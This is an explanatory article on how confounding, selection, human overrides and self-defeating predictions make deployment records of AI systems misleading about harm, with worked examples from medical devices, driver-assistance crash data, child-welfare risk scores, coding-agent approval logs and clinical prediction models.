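# Why deployment data can mislead about AI harm: confounding, selection and predictions that change outcomes

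## What deployment data record and what a safety claim needs

Deployment data are records collected while an AI system is in use, such as crash counts from driverless cars, outcomes of patients whose doctors consult a risk model, logs of when people overruled the system, and transcripts of chatbot conversations. Companies, regulators and journalists often treat these records as direct evidence of how safe a system is. Their appeal over pre-release tests is that they come from real people under real conditions. But a claim that a system is safe or harmful is a claim about what it causes. That depends on both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and no log contains what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians and epidemiologists worked out most of the theory of this problem for drugs and social programmes, and much of it applies to AI.

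Medical devices that use AI or machine learning, for example, look very safe in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the agency's database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023 for 823 such devices: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths, both reported as unrelated to the device.

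The number of reports in the FDA database supports almost no conclusion. The database has no figures on how much the devices are used, so nobody can turn the count into a rate. Fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, and Babic and colleagues point out that their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The absence of reports is no more informative. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 authorised devices and found no problem report for 826 of them, either in the FDA database or in a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had nonetheless recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalls in the whole sample. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found lower rates of adverse events and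 recalls for AI devices than for others that came through the same approval route. Safer products would explain that, but so would lighter use or harms that are harder to notice, such as a tumour that software misses on a scan, which gives no sign of error at the time.

### Three questions behind one count

People use deployment data to try to answer at least three different questions. The first is how often the system would go wrong if nobody caught its mistakes (the unaided error rate). The second is how outcomes with the system in use differ from what they would have been for the same people or situations without it (the deployment effect). The third, often the one people care about most, is what would happen in a new setting, usually one with less supervision (transfer).

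A system can run for years without serious harm and still contain a dangerous fault, as happened with two radiotherapy machines that shared some software, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. He traced the failures to a software bug triggered by certain ways of editing the treatment settings. Separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug blew fuses but did not harm patients. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for the same protection. Staff at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients with one over two years before the same bug caused massive overdoses in two patients, in March and April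 1986, and both died.

On the Therac-20, the unaided error rate was high when beginners used the machine, but a count of patients injured by the bug would have been zero. That count was correct for the Therac-20 as built but useless for predicting harm from its successor, which lacked the circuits and on which the bug killed patients. The manufacturer used similar reasoning. In February 1986 it assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, where a patient had a strange burn, that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although there had been.

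Machine learning gives further reasons to doubt that results from one setting will transfer to another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish the population used to develop and test a model from the population it is later used on, and note that the two may not match. Two deployments can differ in the same way, for instance when a self-driving car that had a human supervisor starts to drive without one.

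### The bias identity

For a given patient, Y is 1 if the patient comes to harm and 0 if not. Y1 is the outcome if the doctor uses an AI tool, and Y0 is the outcome if the doctor does not. The deployment effect for that patient is Y1 − Y0. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, and the other is called the counterfactual outcome, so nobody can observe the effect on a single patient. Statisticians therefore work with averages over groups, written E[ ].

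The comparison that deployment data offer is the harm rate among patients with the tool ("use") minus the rate among patients without it ("no use"):

naive difference = E[Y1 | use] − E[Y0 | no use]

Now subtract and add E[Y0 | use], the harm rate that the first group would have had without the tool:

naive difference = (E[Y1 | use] − E[Y0 | use]) + (E[Y0 | use] − E[Y0 | no use])

The first bracket is the tool's average effect among users. The second is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if the hospital had never bought the tool. Peng Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), calls this gap selection bias. It can be positive or negative, and it can easily be larger than the effect.

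Suppose a hospital has 20,000 patients and doctors use the tool on half of them, mostly the routine cases. Suppose also that using it raises any patient's risk of harm by one percentage point.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patients | 225 harmed of 9,000 (2.5%) | 15 harmed of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Complicated patients | 75 harmed of 1,000 (7.5%) | 585 harmed of 9,000 (6.5%) |
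| All patients | 300 harmed of 10,000 (3.0%) | 600 harmed of 10,000 (6.0%) |

In the bottom row, the tool appears to halve the harm rate. But the patients in the left-hand column were mostly routine cases, and without the tool their harm rate would have been 2%. The average effect among users is therefore 3 − 2 = +1 point, the bias is 2 − 6 = −4 points, and the naive difference is their sum, −3 points. The bias comes from confounding, since case difficulty affects both whether the tool is used and whether harm occurs. If the hospital had assigned the tool by lottery, the bias would have been zero on average, which is the purpose of randomisation.

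More patients would not have corrected the estimate, because a larger sample reduces the error from chance but not the bias. With 100 patients in each group and the same harm rates (3% against 6%), the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8.7 to +2.7 percentage points, which includes the true effect of +1. With 10,000 in each group the interval is −3.6 to −2.4, and with a million it is −3.06 to −2.94. Both of these exclude the true effect, so more data would make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

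This happens with real surveys too. In 2021, two surveys estimated the share of Indian adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares their estimates with official vaccination records. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, was off by 37 percentage points on average. The smaller one, with 2,700 people and a more careful design, was off by 14.

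### When observational data identify an effect

The column for difficulty would have helped the hospital, because the comparison within each row of the table is correct, at +1 point. Analysts often make comparisons this way, with dozens of columns instead of one, but the result is the deployment effect only under certain conditions. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) sets out four: exchangeability, positivity, consistency and non-interference.

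Exchangeability after adjustment for the recorded columns means that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among patients who look alike in the records, those with and without the tool would have fared the same, on average, under the same treatment. This is the condition to worry about most with AI. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Ground(less) Truth* that the people who work with a model often have information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor may have seen a new test result, or a social worker may have heard something on the phone. If that information affects both the use of the system and the outcome, and nobody records it, no adjustment can remove its influence. The analyst cannot test for this, because that would require knowing what the users' outcomes would have been without the tool. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable",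 so one can only argue for it from knowledge of how people came to use the system.

Positivity, or overlap, means that every kind of patient had some chance of getting the tool and some chance of not getting it. If hospital policy requires the tool for everyone in intensive care, the log contains no intensive-care patients without it, and any estimate for that ward is extrapolation. More data would help only if such patients were missing by chance. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines a shortcut for checking risk models, which is to compare their predictions only with the outcomes of patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment altered those outcomes. This shortcut also requires overlap. If doctors give every high-risk patient extra treatment, the comparison includes no high-risk patients.

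Consistency requires one well-defined version of the system, which *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* describes as no hidden versions of the treatment. Unlike a drug, which keeps its formula during a trial, an AI product may get a new model in March and a new alert threshold in June. An average over the year may not describe any of the product's versions, including the one now running.

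Non-interference means that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Vaccination is the textbook violation, since vaccinating one person also protects the people around them. Hospital software can violate it through queues, because a tool that moves one patient up the list for a scan moves another down. If the second patient is in the comparison group, the tool makes that group's results worse and so looks better than it is.

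### Measures of accuracy

The deployment effect concerns outcomes, while other measures describe how well a model's predictions match events. Most of these other measures come from one table. Suppose a model flags patients at high risk of some event, and 100 of 1,000 patients go on to have it.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
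| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of events that the model flagged, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it did not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who had the event, 80 of 170, or 47%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who did not have it, 810 of 830, or 98%. The predictive values depend on how common the event is. If 10 in 1,000 patients had the event instead of 100, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 7%.

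Most models produce a probability and flag a patient when it passes a chosen threshold. Two other measures, discrimination and calibration, don't depend on that threshold. Discrimination, usually given as the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted probability than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

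A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged because the ranking would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. They also argue that good discrimination and calibration together cannot establish that anyone should use a model. That depends on what people do with the predictions and on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

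### Where the mechanisms enter

Causal diagrams, in which an arrow means "affects", help to keep track of what can go wrong. Selection into use, as in the hospital example, looks like this:

use of the system ← difficulty of the case → harm
use of the system → harm

Only the lower arrow is the deployment effect. The naive difference mixes it with the path through difficulty.

An override, a human action that stops or corrects the system, sits between the error and the harm:

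system error → harm
system error → override → harm averted

Outcome records reflect the combined effect of both paths. Forecasting outcomes in a setting without the human requires knowing the effect of the upper path alone. The same was true once the protective circuits were removed.

Performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcomes it is about, forms a chain that can feed back on itself:

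prediction → action → outcome → training data → next prediction

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who trust the model schedule follow-up visits for the patients it flags, so whether a patient is readmitted depends partly on the flag. Earlier work called these visits "confounding" interventions. Feng and colleagues prefer "interfering", because the prediction affects the outcome through the treatment and is not a common cause of both. They distinguish the model's standalone performance, which is its accuracy for outcomes under a fixed treatment, from its accuracy against the outcomes that actually occurred, and show that the two differ when treatment depends on the prediction.

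Selection can also act on the records themselves:

harm → report ← diligence of the manufacturer

A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it in a causal diagram. Igelström and colleagues warn that restricting an analysis to one value of a collider can create associations that do not exist in the population. A study that uses only reported events has this restriction. In the FDA database, a good device whose maker reports faults carefully may have more faults listed than a bad device whose maker does not.

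## How human overrides hide a system's errors

The protective circuits in the Therac-20 kept the beam off when the software failed. With many AI systems a person does that job, less reliably: a driver grabs the wheel, a doctor ignores an alert, a programmer rejects a command. The record of harm then contains only the errors that people missed:

observed harm = errors × (1 − share caught)

An error here is anything the system does, or fails to do, that would lead to harm if nobody stepped in. The share caught is the fraction of errors that a person corrects in time. Take two versions of a driver-assistance system, each with a million miles on the road:

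| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that would cause a crash | 100 | 50 |
| Share the driver catches | 95% | 88% |
| Crashes on record | 5 | 6 |
| Crashes if there were no driver | 100 | 50 |

Version B makes half as many errors but has the worse crash record because its driver is less attentive. Both versions would crash far more often without a driver. As in the hospital example, more data would not help. After 100 million miles, Version A would have about 500 crashes and Version B about 600, so the worse system would still look safer.

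The number of crashes depends on both how many errors the system makes and what share of them the driver catches, so crash counts alone can't show the error rate. We would expect five crashes from 10 errors if the driver catches half of them, or from 500 errors if the driver catches 99%. A small drop in the share caught also raises crashes by a larger proportion when the driver already catches most errors. If that share falls from 95% to 90%, crashes double, which would cancel out a halving of the error rate.

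People's attention also tends to change with the quality of the system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research in which people's reliance on a system varied with the accuracy they had observed. Better software may therefore lower the share of errors that people catch, in which case the crash record will understate the improvement.

Drivers miss hazards they had time to see. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated crashes involving Autopilot, an older Tesla driver-assistance system. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for five seconds or more in 59 crashes, and for over ten seconds in 19 of those. This is good evidence of inattention, but it doesn't show what share of hazards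 drivers catch, because the sample leaves out every hazard that a driver avoided.

### Counting takeovers

A count of human takeovers is not a reliable measure of a system's errors. Companies that test self-driving cars log each switch out of automated mode, which the industry calls a disengagement. Adding the errors that drivers caught to the crashes would give the total number of errors, but a raw count of disengagements includes takeovers that prevented nothing and leaves out errors that the driver missed. Suppose version A's driver gets tired and catches 70 errors instead of 95. Disengagements fall by about a quarter, while crashes rise from 5 to 30. A nervous driver who also takes over 1,000 times as a precaution would raise the count more than tenfold with the same software.

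Definitions of a disengagement also vary. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the section of the California Code of Regulations that covers test vehicles, defines it as a deactivation after the technology fails or when safe operation requires one. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has used the word for any exit from automated mode. Under the narrower definition, the company has to judge whether safety required the takeover, which depends on what would have happened without it. A lenient judgment makes the company look better.

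California has moved away from annual disengagement reports. A draft of its new rules replaced them with incident reports, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The state approved the rules in April 2026, and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new safety metrics.

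Falling disengagements still feature in arguments for safety. Tesla's *Article 39* collects evidence to support European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. It reports that collision and disengagement rates have both fallen, and concludes that FSD is becoming safer even as drivers rely on it more. Using both rates makes the argument stronger than using either alone, because if crashes and necessary takeovers both fall, errors must have fallen too. But if most takeovers are precautions, the total can drop because drivers have become more relaxed, while the number of errors they catch stays the same or even grows.

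### Simulating what the operator prevented

To find out which takeovers were necessary, someone has to work out what the car would have done next. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for Waymo's own cars around Phoenix, Arizona. They covered 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, plus 65,000 miles in 2019 and 2020 with nobody there. Their simulation of each disengagement had up to four steps:

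1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the sensor recordings, and simulated how the car would have continued. They used the software version that the car was running at the time, since later versions had already benefited from lessons learned from the same disengagements.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would ever have overlapped with another road user, assuming that the other road user moved exactly as recorded.
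3. If the two overlapped, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with a prediction of how that person would have reacted to the simulated car.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the contact would have been from the object, the impact speed and the geometry.

Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the car behind hits it because it follows its recorded path, though a real driver would probably have braked.

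The models of other road users cover only the few seconds after a takeover. Each simulates a person who expects the situation to develop in a certain way, notices after a delay that it has not, and then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated the models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, and used separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists, pedestrians and others. For simplicity, the published results use a single response to each situation, although real people's reaction times vary.

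The 47 events consist of 20 real contacts, including very minor ones, and 27 cases in which the operator took over and the simulation predicted contact without the takeover. A plain log of contacts would therefore have contained fewer than half of the events. The usual summary, 18 actual and 29 simulated, counts two of the real contacts as simulated because the simulation predicted a somewhat worse impact if the operator had done nothing.

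Counting only real collisions would also have given a misleading picture of which kinds to expect. Of 16 rear-end collisions, 14 were real, and in nearly all of the 16 someone else drove into the back of the Waymo car. Of 15 angled collisions, the kind typical of junctions, 14 were simulated. An operator can brake when another car pulls out in front, but can do much less about one coming from behind. Angled collisions are also more dangerous, accounting for about a quarter of deaths on comparable US roads, compared with 5% for rear-end collisions. None of the 47 events would have been likely to cause severe injuries. In 17 of them, the chance of at least a minor injury was 10% or more, and 13 of those were simulated.

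Other people's mistakes contributed to nearly all of these events. In ten of the 14 simulated angled collisions, another driver failed to give way. The "errors" in the formula therefore have to include failures to avoid a crash that somebody else started. Those failures still matter for predicting how the car would do on its own.

The simulated figures depend heavily on assumptions about how people behave. In the only head-on case, the simulated Waymo car had already stopped when a car driving the wrong way hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, but a more alert driver might have avoided the collision. The simulation could also have missed contacts, and that error could be larger. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the simulation, which implies over 27,000 disengagements in total. If only one in 1,000 of those with no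 simulated contact would really have ended in contact, perhaps because another driver was looking at a phone, the number of contacts prevented would roughly double. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the models are proprietary.

Schwall and colleagues also caution that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to learn much about serious crashes, and that their operators were not typical drivers. Waymo picked people with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. An ordinary owner of a driver-assistance system might catch a very different share of its errors. Waymo now also runs cars with nobody at the wheel, and the crash counts for those cars don't need to be adjusted for crashes an operator prevented.

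### Crashes just after a takeover

Sometimes the driver takes over too late and crashes anyway. The system is then off at the moment of impact, and whoever keeps the statistics has to decide whether to attribute the crash to it. They usually apply an attribution window, counting the crash as assisted if the system was active at any time within a set number of seconds before impact.

Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, to allow for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take control. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, uses 30 seconds. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that drivers facing an unexpected danger can take much longer than five seconds to respond, so Tesla's rule leaves out some crashes to which FSD may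 have contributed. Tesla described an earlier version of the rule as a way to keep its statistics "conservative" (reproduced in InsideEVs, *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*). The rule is more conservative than counting only crashes in which the system was on at impact, but less conservative than NHTSA's.

The choice of time cutoff can matter a great deal, because a crash no longer counted as assisted may be counted as manual instead. Suppose people drive 100 million miles with a system and 100 million without it. The system was active in the last five seconds before impact in 40 crashes. The driver had switched it off between five and 30 seconds before impact in ten more, and it was not active at any point in the last 30 seconds in 60.

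| | Assisted crashes | Manual crashes | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second window | 40 | 70 | 43% |
| 30-second window | 50 | 60 | 17% |

A longer window can also count crashes that the system did not cause. If a driver switches the system off, drives normally for 25 seconds and is then hit at a red light, a 30-second window includes the crash. That is reasonable for NHTSA's purpose of finding crashes worth following up, since investigators can discard the irrelevant ones later, but it is less suitable for comparing crash rates. The best evidence would be the number of crashes at each interval after a takeover, which would show how far the result depends on the cut-off. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's five-second rule and what it had concluded.

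Crash data omit any error that the driver corrected in time to avoid a crash, whatever time window is used to attribute crashes to the system. Some of these errors appear in complaints instead. When NHTSA wrote to Tesla about traffic violations by FSD, such as entering junctions against a red light, it had 62 potentially relevant complaints but only 14 crash reports under its crash-reporting order. Complaints have no reliable denominator for calculating an error rate either, but they can reveal a type of error before it has caused many crashes.

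### Overriding a wrong score

People also override systems that only give advice, and in these cases it is usually hard to tell whether the override was right. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a chance to find out. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home is high enough, the model flags the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide not to investigate.

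Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with scores recalculated later from the correct data. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required staff to investigate. They point out that a randomised trial with false scores would be unethical.

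Staff made some use of the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that the correctly calculated score would have flagged, up from 58% before. But they often did not follow scores that were wrong. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Of the cases that should have been flagged, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

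Staff were not as good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those the tool had flagged wrongly. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong flags, but they also rejected 34% of all flags, so some of the 43% must reflect a general willingness to reject flags rather than detection of the fault.

The results of visits to families give some support to the staff's judgement. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. However, the recalculated score is only a prediction, and staff had good reasons to depart even from a correctly calculated score, such as what the caller had said. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

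The county's staff had two advantages that people supervising other systems may lack. They could check the original records, which still showed the information missing from the score, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. If not, the same fault could do more harm a few years later, even if the software stayed the same.

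People can also rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite available information that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone follows bad advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person.

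An override can itself be the dangerous act. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The finding came from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents. A crash like that can count as assisted under either attribution window, although the driver's own action overrode the system. The formula therefore needs another term:

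observed harm = errors × (1 − share caught) + harm caused by overrides

With this term, a system could have a worse record under supervision than it would have alone. Its supervised record therefore does not prove whether the software is good or bad.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

AI coding agents produce detailed logs of human supervision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and by default it asks for permission first. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of these requests. An approval doesn't always mean that the user checked the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

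An approval rate alone cannot distinguish careful users from careless ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 would do damage. A careful user rejects those 50 and another 20 that were harmless. A careless user rejects 70 at random, which on average stops only three or four of the harmful ones. Both users approve 93% of the requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in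 when something needs correcting.

That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the logs. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start than those who gave up after ten, so the trend may partly reflect who stayed. The default setting requires approvals, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting they dislike.

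Interruptions are no better than disengagements as a count of errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% interrupted because they already had enough help to continue alone, and 5% because they had changed the requirements. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations to check.

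Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate makes the fall in interventions more informative, because the fall alone could equally have meant that staff had stopped checking. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies build on its models. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. But a customer may later review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see, and could catch an error that the log records as an action nobody stopped.

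## Why preventing harm makes an accurate model look wrong

In medicine, timely treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give the patient fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays up. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will count the warning as a false alarm.

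A prediction is self-defeating when it prompts action that prevents the predicted outcome. Treatments that prevent the predicted outcome are usually called confounding (or interfering) medical interventions.

Suppose a model flags 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 25 of the other 800 would have the event the model predicts. Doctors treat 80% of the flagged patients, including 80 of the 100 who would have the event. Treatment prevents half of those 80 events, or 40.

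| | Without treatment | On record |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 200 flagged patients | 100 | 60 |
| Events among 800 unflagged patients | 25 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 50% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (100 of 125) | 71% (60 of 85) |
| Specificity | 89% (775 of 875) | 85% (775 of 915) |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | 97% | 97% |

The model ranks and flags patients exactly as it did before, and 40 people are better off, but 70% of its alerts now look false instead of 50%. The PPV fell by 40%, from 50% to 30%, because treatment prevented 40% of the flagged patients' events. Only the NPV stays the same, because it depends on the unflagged patients, whose treatment did not change. A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. If doctors treated every flagged patient and prevented 90% of the events, the apparent PPV would be 5% and the apparent sensitivity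 29%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. In real records, they found patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated. They marked some of these patients as treated and changed some of the bad outcomes among them to good ones. As they raised the treatment rate and the treatment's success rate towards 100%, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients who deteriorated tended to have lower risk scores than patients who didn't. With nearly all of the flagged patients saved, most of those who still deteriorated were patients the model had missed.

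A hospital that sees such a decline in accuracy may retrain or abandon a model that is helping its patients. But the model may also have really become less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes models of kidney injury that researchers built on 2003 hospital records and tested on admissions up to 2012. The models increasingly overestimated the risk, as a model would appear to do if its alerts were preventing injuries. Because the researchers tested these models on past records, changes in the patients and their care were more likely causes than successful alerts.

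Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If they nearly always do, a fall in apparent accuracy may be a sign of success, but it does not prove that the model helped patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also cause harm while its measured performance remains stable. *TRIPOD+AI*, a widely used reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its measured performance.

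### Estimating accuracy without the alerts

A hospital could measure the model's accuracy directly by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to justify once doctors rely on them. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back. Their method needs the deployment effect across all patients, CE. In the example, the event rate is 8.5% with the model and 12.5% without it, so CE is −0.04. The corrected measures are:

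PPV = P(event | alert) − CE / P(alert)

sensitivity = 1 − P(event | no alert) × P(no alert) / (P(event) − CE)

specificity = P(no event | no alert) × P(no alert) / (1 − P(event) + CE)

P(event | alert) is the share of flagged patients who had the event on record, and the other terms work the same way. With the recorded figures from the example:

PPV = 0.30 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.50

sensitivity = 1 − (0.03125 × 0.80) / (0.085 + 0.04) = 1 − 0.025 / 0.125 = 0.80

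Both match the values without treatment, and the third formula likewise gives the original specificity of 89%. NPV needs no correction.

The difficulty is finding CE, because the event rate without the model is counterfactual. The simplest estimate is the event rate before the model's launch, but this works only if nothing else has changed, and hospitals get new drugs, new staff and different patients. Ansari and colleagues therefore calculate CE from the treatment:

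CE = (effect on patients treated after launch × share treated after launch) − (effect on patients treated before launch × share treated before launch)

If nobody in the example received the treatment before launch, the second term is zero. After launch, doctors treated 160 patients, or 16%, and prevented 40 events among them. The effect on the treated is therefore −40/160, or −0.25, and CE is −0.25 × 0.16 = −0.04.

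Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors, who differed in how much they used the alerts. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the recorded sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the recorded PPV about 65% below. The same rise in the worked example lowers the recorded PPV by 40%, because the treatment there prevents a smaller share of the flagged patients' events. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, even when something else that influenced treatment, such as a new lab test, was introduced after the model.

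The simulations support the algebra, but a real hospital would also have to know the treatment's effect. If it estimates the effect from its own records, unmeasured confounding can bias the result. Suppose the hospital in the example underestimates the effect, at −0.15, because doctors treated patients who were sicker than the records suggest. The corrected PPV is then 42% instead of 50%. If the confounding is the same before and after launch, this error is proportional to the rise in the treatment rate. Ansari and colleagues point out that if the treatment is a bed in a full intensive care unit, the model cannot raise the number of patients treated, so the error nearly disappears. But a model that changes who gets the beds could also change the confounding, so the error might remain.

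The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, but doctors may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Suppose they withhold treatment they would otherwise have given, and ten more unflagged patients have the event. Even with a correct estimate of CE, now −0.03, the formulas give a PPV of 45% and a sensitivity of 72%. The same problem can arise if doctors see the risk score as well as the alert. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, whereas many hospital models update their scores several times an hour.

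### Detecting a decline over time

Hospitals may care less about a model's exact accuracy than about noticing quickly when it gets worse. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* proposes a way to do this using only patients who received standard care. If doctors follow the model, these patients are mostly low-risk, so the model's overall AUC or error rate among them can be misleading. Calibration is more robust. About 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event, however few such patients there are, as long as doctors decide whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded information that the analysis accounts for.

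The procedure keeps a running total, called a cumulative sum, of the differences between outcomes and predictions, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds what chance would explain. For example, in 1,000 untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20%, chance typically moves the total by about 13 events in either direction. If the true risk is now 25%, the total will rise by about 50.

Doctors may also use information that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks. The procedure can still work if the resulting bias stays constant, because it then cancels out when the analyst looks for a change. But the bias changes if doctors change how they choose whom to treat, which they could do as they come to trust the model more.

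Doctors' trust in a model can also delay the detection of changes in risk. In one set of simulations, doctors who trusted the model treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risks changed most among the highest-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting doctors, because few of those patients remained untreated. When risks changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference.

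*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compared six procedures for the hospital readmission model described earlier, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment. The researchers tried each of three criteria with records of doctors' own decisions, and again with data in which chance partly determined who got an appointment.

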